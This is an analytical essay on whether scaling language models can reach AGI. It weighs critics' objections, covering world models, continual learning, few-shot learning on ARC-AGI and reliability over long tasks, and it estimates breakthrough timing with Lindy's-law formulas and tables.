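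If models do need visual data, plenty of video is available. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours about every half hour. LeCun's deeper objection is to the method of learning. Nobody can predict every pixel of the next second of a video, because leaves and crowds can move in too many ways. He wants networks to predict an abstract description of what comes next and ignore unpredictable details.

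In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested this kind of training on text by giving a small network several descriptions of the same picture and training it to represent them all in nearly the same way. Because the descriptions share a scene but differ in wording, the network learns to keep the scene and discard the wording. A model that predicts the next word learns instead from the beginning and continuation of a single document, which share an author's style as well as content. Balestriero and LeCun argue that such a model wastes part of its capacity on that style.

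They then compared the text models with DINOv2, a network trained only on images. For each of 1,024 pictures, DINOv2 picks the ten most similar pictures, and the text model picks the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of choices that match, which would be about 1% by chance. Their network, with 109 million parameters, scored 18.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times as large, scored 15.4%. On the same collection of texts, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many training samples as the new method to reach the same score.

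The result is narrower than one AI influencer's declaration that LeCun had been right, which Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. The test measures whether two networks represent the same things as similar, not whether either can solve a problem, and the small network can't hold a conversation or write a program. The language models in the comparison date from 2024. The method also needs several descriptions of each scene, and an image-captioning program wrote most of them, so some information from images reached the text model indirectly. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with paraphrases not generated from the images, the score in a smaller version of the experiment fell from 10.7% to 6.0%.

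The experiment even counts somewhat against the idea that text is insufficient, because the network that agreed best with a vision model was trained without images. This suggests that text contains more information about the visible world than next-word prediction efficiently extracts. The ordinary language models also agreed more with DINOv2 at the largest sizes, so on this measure the weakness shrinks slowly with scale.

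Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs Can't Jump* that some science needs more than text. He starts from Einstein's account of discovery, in which a scientist leaps from experience to new principles and then deduces their consequences. Models can find patterns and make deductions, but Zahavy thinks the leap depends on imagining a physical situation, such as a falling man who doesn't feel his own weight. If he is right, no amount of computation would let a text model pass the Einstein Test. But one discovery is weak evidence about what discovery in general requires, and nobody has published a fair trial of the test. This year's mathematical results also needed new ideas, but those ideas didn't begin with a physical experience.

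### Learning after training

Companies normally fix a language model's parameters when they release it. They may collect feedback, train a new version and release it months later, but in between the model learns nothing lasting from its users, as Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. A new employee is not much use on the first day, but after six months knows the clients, the office politics and which parts of the software break. A model starts every job without that kind of knowledge unless somebody supplies it again.

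Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies don't use AI more because it can't learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he rejects the usual explanation that new technology takes a long time to spread, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". He cites Steven Byrnes's point that skilled, experienced immigrants fit into an economy very quickly. An AI that could learn on the job should find it at least as easy. Patel still expects AGI within a decade or two.

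Developers have several substitutes for lasting learning. A model can read hundreds of pages of background before it starts, though this takes up space in its context window, the text it can consider at once. It can write notes and read them next time. When the window fills up, the model can summarise what has happened and continue from the summary (compaction). *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that these tools will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use them better. It reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 would bring up an irrelevant note about an apple whenever the note was in its memory, whereas Claude ignored it.

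Byrnes thinks no such tool can replace changes to the parameters. He imagines training a model on text with all of linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. The model is then given the best linear algebra textbooks in its context window and unlimited scratch paper. Byrnes predicts it still couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is how a transformer processes text. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding an eigenvector requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A deep subject needs more of these steps than the model has layers. A student solves this by learning, and after a few weeks can read a sentence about matrices without effort. The model's parameters haven't changed, so it has to build up the same ideas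 again for every sentence, including those in its own notes.

The main reply is that a model can pass conclusions from its top layers back to its bottom layers by writing them down. Once it has worked out a useful way to think about matrices, it can describe that in words its lower layers handle easily, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing good explanations. Byrnes answers that these notes only make the textbook longer, and that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one reading, the model can't write one that does.

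Nobody has run the experiment, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question because the models' training had already covered the relevant fields. GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence against Byrnes's claim, since it invented a compact notation for unfamiliar games and used the notation to plan. But the notation was simple compared with linear algebra, and Astra discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

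The more direct solution is to let the parameters keep changing. Simple versions make a model forget some of what it knew, because the same parameters store old and new knowledge. In February 2026, the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI presented a separate network that reads a document and produces a small set of changes to a language model's parameters, without a slow round of training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares present models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, but argues that lasting changes to the parameters may be closer than most people assume.

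Some people at Anthropic agree. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it in a satisfying way in 2026. That year is almost over, and Genewein and colleagues still describe fixed parameters as part of today's recipe. Scale alone can't remove this weakness, because it comes from how companies train and release models. Longer contexts and better notes have made it matter less in practice but haven't removed it.

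### Learning new tasks from a few examples

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A program can be very skilled because it has been trained on every task it is given. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He thought language models mostly stored patterns and reapplied them. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing so much of the field into language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

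Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test for intelligence in this sense. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver needs almost no knowledge. Two people who tried the private set of the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Language models grew enormously over four years but hardly improved at this. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times more computation. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

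The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best models still scored less than 0.5% in May 2026. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives the scores of two other models available by then.

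| Version | Model or entry | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | Chollet, in Willison |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | Chollet, in Willison |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (December 2024) | 75.7% to 87.5% | Chollet, in Willison |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry (2025) | 24% | *ARC Prize 2025* |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.43% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Pixel Magazine |
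| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Pixel Magazine |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | Pixel Magazine |

In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed it when it got long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits this software, or harness, for the result. But the harness gives Astra memory, not hints about the games, and the effect is largest when the model reasons least. At the lowest effort setting above none, Astra scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn new games was therefore an inability to remember what it had just learned. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI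 should manage with notes alone.

Chollet's definition is about efficiency, so the number of actions matters as well as the score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. It expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted.

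After these results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date. His organisation still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus took the notation as support for his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Marcus may be right that AGI needs such models, but OpenAI's training produced them without anyone building them in by hand.

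This weakness barely shrank while developers mainly enlarged pretraining, but it shrank very fast once they added reasoning. The cause of the 2026 jump is less clear, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Developers may also have trained on similar games once ARC-AGI-3 was public. That would weaken the result as evidence of general learning, though the private games were still new to the model.

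### Reliability over long jobs

In 2023, LeCun gave a reason why language models should fail at long tasks. Suppose each token has a small chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer is correct less than 1% of the time.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that models can't recover from mistakes. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and they usually do better when they write more. METR's measurements of software tasks also don't fit a constant risk of failure. If the risk were the same in every minute of work, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would then imply an 80% horizon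 of 44 minutes, but the forum user tdko noted that it was 25. For GPT-6, Huxiu reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, while a constant risk would imply almost four hours for the latter.

The fall is steeper because models are uneven. GPT-5 always failed some tasks near its horizon, and it will also have always failed some much shorter ones. Checking the work or trying again helps with occasional slips, but not much with tasks the model always fails.

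On these figures, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 and the 80% horizon less than threefold, so reliability improved more slowly than the ability to succeed sometimes. Other measurements are more favourable. Todd's figure of three hours at 80% in April presumably comes from a different set of tasks, and METR found similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons up to May. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* also points out that people fail more often on longer tasks, and argues that by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, models' success rate fell with task length about as fast as people's.

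Many jobs need much more than 80% reliability, and nobody has measured the horizon at 99%. METR says measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, extending METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds when the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, and about seven minutes when it is three hours. The result depends too heavily on the 80% horizon to show which jobs are safe to hand over.

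METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times know as little about the project as a new contractor would. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Huxiu reports that an AI system running a real shop in San Francisco on its own fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave without considering them, and lost $62,000 in four months. New shops run by people often lose money too, but a competent manager would have paid the rent on time.

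Scale and new methods have both reduced this weakness, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. The weakness overlaps with the lack of continual learning, because a shop manager who remembered past mistakes would repeat fewer of them.

### Predictions from March 2025

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis combined several of these objections in March 2025 and predicted what would follow. He expected that no known way of improving language models would be enough for AGI. Few of his predictions included probabilities or exact tests, so scoring them requires some judgment.

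| Prediction | By late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger models, up to a GPT-6 around 2029, will bring small improvements and nothing fundamental | GPT-6 came out in 2026 and went from near zero to 62.7% on unfamiliar games | Wrong about the models, less clearly wrong about pretraining alone |
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026 | Right about the result, too early on the date |
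| Longer chains of thought probably won't "solve" mathematics | Models have settled famous open problems, but mathematics as a whole isn't solved | Looking doubtful |
| Reinforcement learning won't generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | Models still do worse when people judge the work | Largely right so far |
| Models will be reliable in familiar environments and fail outside them | Astra learned unfamiliar games, but AI did poorly at running a shop | Mixed |
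| Someone will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that will lead to AGI | | Open |

Ruthenis was strongest on why progress would be uneven. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and models still do better at work that can be checked than at work that can't. He was weakest on how far models would get despite that gap. In a discussion of his predictions, he said that language models had already reached most of their potential for general reasoning with GPT-3.5, and that later gains were "window dressing". That claim is very hard to reconcile with what models did in mathematics in 2026. He had also said that if models solved mathematics, his other predictions might no longer hold.

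The last prediction matters most for the argument from scaling, and its deadline is still several years away. A new approach found in 2032 would confirm it, unless the current approach reaches AGI first.

### What researchers have said in surveys

Most researchers who answered surveys doubted that scaling was enough, but the surveys are old. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language processing, and counted the answers of 327 who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. The respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

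In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Neither group was a random sample of the people who build the largest models. More importantly, the wording allows people with very different forecasts to give the same answer. Someone who thinks that language models need continual learning, and that developers will add it in two years, could honestly say that scaling current approaches is unlikely to work, and so could someone who expects no AGI this century. The first person accepts a broad version of the second premise, which the other rejects. The answers also predate the models that made Chollet change his forecast, so they are only weak evidence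 about what researchers would say now.

### When a missing ability refutes the limit

A weakness in today's models refutes the limit on AGI's difficulty only if AGI needs the missing ability and no affordable extension of the current approach can supply it. Critics usually argue for the first condition and assume the second. That assumption is risky, as the example of learning new tasks from a few examples shows. Chollet was right that AGI needs this ability and that larger pretraining runs were not providing it, but an extension that did provide it turned out to be affordable.

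Whether AGI needs a particular ability depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, it has to keep learning, as people do throughout their lives. Under OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work, retraining a model every few weeks might be enough.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI needs continual learning and thinks there is a 30% chance that no extension costing less than $1 trillion will supply it. Then there is a 27% chance that this missing ability defeats the argument at that price. Someone with the same view of all four weaknesses can't treat the four risks as independent, because one advance may fix several of them. Better memory, for example, raised Astra's score on new games and would probably help with long jobs.

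An extension may also need research, which costs money. If finding a way for models to keep learning takes $200 billion, c rises by $200 billion, but there is still a limit on how hard AGI can be. The argument fails only if spending any amount up to c would not be enough. The critics have strong evidence that language models lack continual learning, but so far only theoretical arguments that developers can't add it.

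## Unknown obstacles and how long they would delay AGI

Even if developers fixed every weakness that critics have named, language models might still fall short of AGI because of an obstacle nobody has thought of. This objection is hard to test because it doesn't predict where models will fail. It also needs an estimate of the delay, since a forty-year delay would change people's plans but a two-year one would hardly affect them.

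### Why early success might not last

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, from early 2023, Joar Skalse points out that a method can solve an easy version of a problem without being able to solve the full version. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple tests, can label 45% of the pictures in a standard image collection correctly, but nobody can get them to 99%. Searching through possible moves, with some clever shortcuts, was enough to beat any human at chess but not at Go. The steady progress of chess programs gave no sign that the method would fall short at Go.

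Skalse compares scaling to reaching the Moon by ladder. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material in it, so in theory a large enough project could get there. He makes a similar point with a program that stores every text it has seen and predicts whichever continuation was most common. With enough text and memory, it would predict as well as anyone could want. If good enough prediction amounts to AGI, this program is also a route to AGI, but it would need far more text than people will ever write. A route to AGI therefore puts a useful limit on how hard AGI can be only if people could have the resources to follow it.

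Language models learn far more from each text than that program would, and scaling laws describe how quickly their loss falls as they are scaled up. But nobody has a formula for predicting from a model's loss whether it could run a company, and a smooth trend can end without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s when manufacturers found further increases too costly.

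Driverless cars are a more worrying comparison, because their progress slowed close to the goal. Skalse thinks that a few years before he wrote, most people would have expected them to be much easier to build than programs that write fiction. Test cars drove well in ordinary traffic long before companies were willing to remove the driver. The remaining mistakes happened in rare situations, and fixing one often did little to prevent the next. Several companies promised driverless cars by about 2020, and most missed their dates. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the obstacles delayed them by years but not permanently.

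Skalse also points to past forecasts that were wrong. Early AI researchers expected vision and movement to be easy compared with planning and reasoning, and found the reverse. Many people thought a program would need abstract ideas, such as control of the centre, to beat the best chess players, but searching through moves was enough. These errors give us equally good reason to distrust confident forecasts of AGI and confident claims that an ability is out of reach. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

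In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi asks what justifies expecting the progress to continue. He thinks a strong mind needs many separate ideas about how to learn. Evolution found them through a very long and varied search, and people have found only a few. He understands the opposing argument to be that models keep succeeding at new tasks, so research will soon produce models that succeed at truly original ones too. He sees no reason to accept that this conclusion follows.

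Demski, who gave about even odds to rapidly self-improving AI by 2029, thinks companies can change course when a method stops producing gains. By his account, developers have raised the limits of imitation twice, in 2022 by training on people's judgments and in 2024 by training on checkable problems.

Another participant, Mateusz, compared the exchange to whack-a-mole. He argued that Tsvi can name a shortcoming and Demski can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds Demski should expect shortcomings that neither of them has thought of. Demski replied that researchers trying to build AGI have unlimited attempts, so if they miss an obstacle and the model falls short, they try again. He added that models don't have to overcome every obstacle themselves, because once they are good enough at AI research, they can help find the remaining fixes.

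Demski's reply argues convincingly that researchers would eventually get past an unknown obstacle, but if they need unlimited attempts, that could take unlimited time. On originality, later events have supported his view. He and Tsvi agreed in 2025 that models did badly at novel tasks, and Demski described proofs that assumed, without saying so, what they were supposed to show. But in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

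### Limits that models have already passed

In 2021, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next word could not give it coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he rejects the comparison between scaling language models and trying to reach the Moon with a tower or a hot-air balloon. He argues that physical laws explain why a tower or balloon can't get there, but no such law applies to language models. Critics have instead proposed a series of limits, and models have exceeded them.

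Carlini lists four limits on models that people might still believe in, and notes that models had already partly overcome three of them. The first is that models can't generalise from a few examples, but o3 did so on Chollet's puzzles. The second is that they can't do better than their training data, but models trained on weak players' chess games played better than any of those players. The third is that they can reason only a fixed number of steps ahead, but writing out intermediate steps has weakened this claim. Carlini thought the fourth, that models can't produce new knowledge, might be the last to hold, but models have since produced new knowledge in mathematics.

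Limits that other people predicted for scaling have fared similarly. In 2022 Marcus warned that scaling was "an empirical observation, not a guaranteed, continued law of nature", and pointed out that size hardly seemed to help models understand indirect answers. For example, if someone asks whether you left fingerprints and you answer that you wore gloves, you mean no. The best model got 80.6% of such questions right, and Marcus thought that getting stuck at about 80% on even one such important task might end the case for scaling. A model that can settle open problems in mathematics would presumably get the fingerprints question right.

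This record is encouraging, but a single real obstacle could stop models from reaching AGI. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes the mathematician Laplace's rule that if something has succeeded n times in a row and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it fails next time is 1/(n + 2). If we count Carlini's four lines and his own mistake from 2021 as five successes, the chance that the next proposed limit holds is one in seven. But if ten more limits lie between today's models and AGI, the same reasoning gives only a 6/16 chance, or 38%, that models pass all of them. Even this may be too high, because people remember the lines that models crossed more readily than the weaknesses that remain, such as the lack of continual learning.

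Carlini still expects something fundamental to get in the way, though he has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". His only evidence is that scaling a technology up by many orders of magnitude tends to cause unforeseen problems. He isn't sure who bears the burden of proof when a trend has held for six orders of magnitude and someone predicts three more, so he keeps wide margins of error. He wouldn't be surprised if within three to five years models did most economically useful mental work better than experts, or if in five years they were only better and cheaper in ordinary ways.

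The possibility of an obstacle nobody can describe seems to lower the probability that scaling is enough, but it gives no reason to choose a particular figure, such as 5% or 50%. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires estimating how long it would take to find a way past the obstacle.

### A formula for the delay

Scott Alexander makes such an estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how big a change that would be. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, in which today's models share a recent ancestor with all other chatbots and a much older one with everything that uses deep learning, meaning networks with many layers. LeCun thinks AGI could still be a kind of deep learning, though not a language model. In that case, the field went wrong with the transformer in 2017, and the missing idea might be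 about as important as the transformer. If the field went wrong earlier, researchers may need something as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

To turn these ages into forecasts, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Suppose the last advance of a given size came a years ago. Treat the present as a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next, and let u be the fraction of the gap that has already passed. This fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The whole gap is a/u years long, so the remaining wait is a/u − a. That is longer than t whenever u is less than a/(a + t), which gives

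P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t).

Setting t to a gives one half, so there is an even chance that the next advance comes within another a years. Setting t to a/3 gives three-quarters, so there is a one-in-four chance that it comes within a/3 years.

| Size of the missing advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
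| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander concludes that even someone who is sure language models can't become AGI should give the missing advance a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. People who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it in about the same time.

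To forecast AGI itself, we also need the probability that scaling reaches it without a breakthrough. If scaling has a 30% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, and AGI otherwise needs one breakthrough the size of the transformer, the probability of AGI within ten years is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.53, or 67%. The next table repeats this calculation for other views. It assumes that AGI follows the last breakthrough immediately, and that the wait for a second breakthrough starts when the first is found and follows the same formula.

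| What AGI needs if scaling isn't enough | Scaling has no chance | 10% chance | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough the size of the transformer | 53% | 57% | 67% | 81% |
| One the size of deep learning | 38% | 45% | 57% | 75% |
| Two the size of the transformer, in sequence | 20% | 28% | 44% | 68% |

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, gives AGI essentially no chance of arriving by October 2032 and cites the large majority of experts who doubt that scaling language models will lead to it. But if AGI needs one breakthrough the size of the transformer, the formula gives it a 40% chance of arriving in the next six years. To support such a low forecast, Bouchard would also need to argue that AGI requires several breakthroughs or that each takes a long time to turn into a working system.

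### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one number, the age of the last advance, and Ord stresses that it depends on knowing "exactly nothing" else. It can be right on average and still be a poor guide. If you guess that everyone will live for as many more years as they have lived already, then across all the years of people's lives, half your guesses will be too high and half too low, but you will have told every 80-year-old to expect to reach 160. You can guess much better once you know how people age.

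The formula also gives very wide ranges. The physicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning to predict how long 44 Broadway plays would run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges, but those ranges run from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age. For the transformer, that means a wait of between three months and 351 years. *Against the Copernicans* (2007) objects in general to deriving precise probabilities from so little data.

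Alexander defends the method in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If all you know about a geyser is when it last erupted, you shouldn't expect to see it erupt in the next hour if the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, but you probably should if it was ten minutes ago. He thinks anyone who treats AI as equally mysterious should start from Lindy's Law, and anyone who rejects it should explain what they know that justifies a different forecast.

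The history of AI provides a rough test of the formula. By Alexander's dates, multi-layer networks were ten years old in 1977, so the formula would have given an even chance of an equally large advance within ten years. That advance, deep learning, came 33 years later. In 2009, a year before it arrived, the formula would have given only a 19% chance of such an advance within ten years. The estimated chance is always lowest just before a breakthrough, because that is when the most time has passed since the last one.

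People know more about AI research than its age. New ideas usually get harder to find, but Alexander argues that growing fields add researchers fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has added them unusually quickly, so he regards the age-based formula as an upper limit on the wait. If advances arrive at a steady average rate, though, a formula based on that rate fits better. Deep learning and the transformer came seven years apart, and one advance every seven years would give a 76% chance of at least one in the next ten years.

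The sceptic in Patel's 2023 dialogue measures the interval differently. The LSTM, a standard design for processing text before the transformer, dates from the 1990s. The sceptic argues that models need a bigger gain in learning efficiency than the field achieved in the 20 years between the two designs, and that researchers have already found the easy improvements. If advances come once every 20 years on average, the chance of one within ten years is 39%. Alexander's 53% lies between these estimates, so it is a reasonable rough average, but it isn't accurate to the nearest percentage point.

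The list of landmarks is also debatable. Alexander chose it knowing what had succeeded, but it is hard to tell which papers will matter when they first appear. The transformer's inventors, for example, designed it to improve machine translation. The missing breakthrough could already exist in a paper that few people have noticed, in which case the delay would be the time it takes someone to scale it up. Much of the progress also came from work that would never appear on such a list. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, reports a comparison of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, mostly because researchers had got better at filtering and generating text.

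AI itself could speed up the search for solutions. Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are already good at, because both reward persistence and combining known ideas. The researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier using ideas that already existed.

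Patel also thinks models can measure their progress towards a breakthrough, for example by testing a new learning method's loss on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining measures that models can't satisfy by cheating. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, worked for translation and then for general text and images.

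If AI doubled the rate of breakthroughs, ten years of research would produce as many as 20 years at the current rate. The chance of a transformer-sized advance would rise from 53% to 69%, and the chance of two in sequence from 20% to 40%. So far, however, there is evidence of AI speeding up research only for smaller improvements, not for inventing new methods.

### How many breakthroughs

The forecast depends most on how many breakthroughs AGI needs, which is also the hardest input to estimate. In the forecast, AGI has an even chance of arriving within nine years if it needs one breakthrough the size of the transformer. That period grows to 28 years if it needs two in sequence, because either one could take a very long time.

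The 20% figure for two breakthroughs within ten years is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the speed of the first is no guide to the speed of the second. Ord shows that the same formula for a single wait can arise from a constant but unknown rate of discovery. Each year without a breakthrough is then evidence that the rate is low, while a quick breakthrough is evidence that it is high, so the next is likely to come quickly too. If both breakthroughs share one unknown rate, the chance of getting them within ten years is 0.526 squared, or 28%. The chance would be the same if two teams pursued one breakthrough each at the same time, with independent waits.

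The same calculation gives 15% for three breakthroughs and 4% for five. Someone who agrees with Tsvi that a mind needs many ideas we still lack can therefore accept Alexander's formula and still expect AGI to take decades. Tsvi infers the number of missing ideas from how much searching evolution did. But evolution also had to discover neurons, sight and movement. Engineers can already build usable versions of many of the things it found, and nobody has a way to count the rest.

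A single advance, for example in memory, might also fix several of the weaknesses that critics list, so AGI could require far fewer breakthroughs than there are weaknesses.

### From a breakthrough to AGI

Turning a breakthrough into a finished system takes time. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up. Companies now have the hardware, so if someone discovered a new paradigm in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly supply enough computation to train a network the size of a human brain.

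This claim matters almost as much as the number of breakthroughs. If turning the discovery into AGI takes two years, researchers must make the discovery within eight years to reach AGI in ten, and the chance of that falls from 53% to 47%. With a five-year delay like the one before ChatGPT, it falls to 36%. If AGI needs two breakthroughs, a five-year delay after the second cuts the chance from 20% to 8%. The delay may be longer than five years, because transformer-based models have had nine years of development and still aren't AGI in Hassabis's sense.

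The development of reasoning models supports Alexander's view. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within a year AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But reasoning was added to existing language models. A method that replaced the transformer might need different data and software, and perhaps different chips. Its developers would also have to find out which parts of it were worth scaling up.

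Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a method very different from language models, one that could improve suddenly. One reply to his *Foom and Doom 1* argues that even such a method would take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range of ability. On this view, the method would probably work first on a very large cluster of chips. Somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

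In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Given the existing hardware, a delay of one or two years is therefore plausible, but a delay of a few months would be unusual.

### Either the present method or a new one

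Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader version of Alexander's argument, in which AGI could arrive early either through language models or through whatever replaces them. In a 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, he said of the AI of that time, "This thing alone cannot end the world" (*Full Transcript*), but he thought some of the money going into the field would probably accomplish something. Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, thinks Yudkowsky has only medium confidence that dangerous AI will involve language models at all.

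Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it isn't clear whether language models can reach superintelligence, but they expect researchers to keep overcoming obstacles, if necessary with a different kind of AI.

The argument is valid as long as we estimate the chance of a new method assuming that language models have failed. In that case, AGI is probably harder than it looks today, and investors may provide less money. One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that the success of language models is the only reason anyone expects AGI very soon. If they stall, there is much less reason to expect a quick replacement.

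Carlini uses the space programme as an example of how funding can fall. NASA's share of the American federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within about five years and never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. Something similar happened with the speed record for aircraft. Engineers moved from propellers to jets as each technology reached its limits, but Alexander notes that after about 3,500 km/h nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

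Alexander expects a stall in AI to be short, because companies would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, find one that worked and go back to scaling. But he also thinks they won't risk a new paradigm while the present one still works. This fits poorly with his formula, which gives a 53% chance of a transformer-sized breakthrough in the next ten years. If the serious search began only after a stall in 2030, it would have six of those years, and the chance would be 40%.

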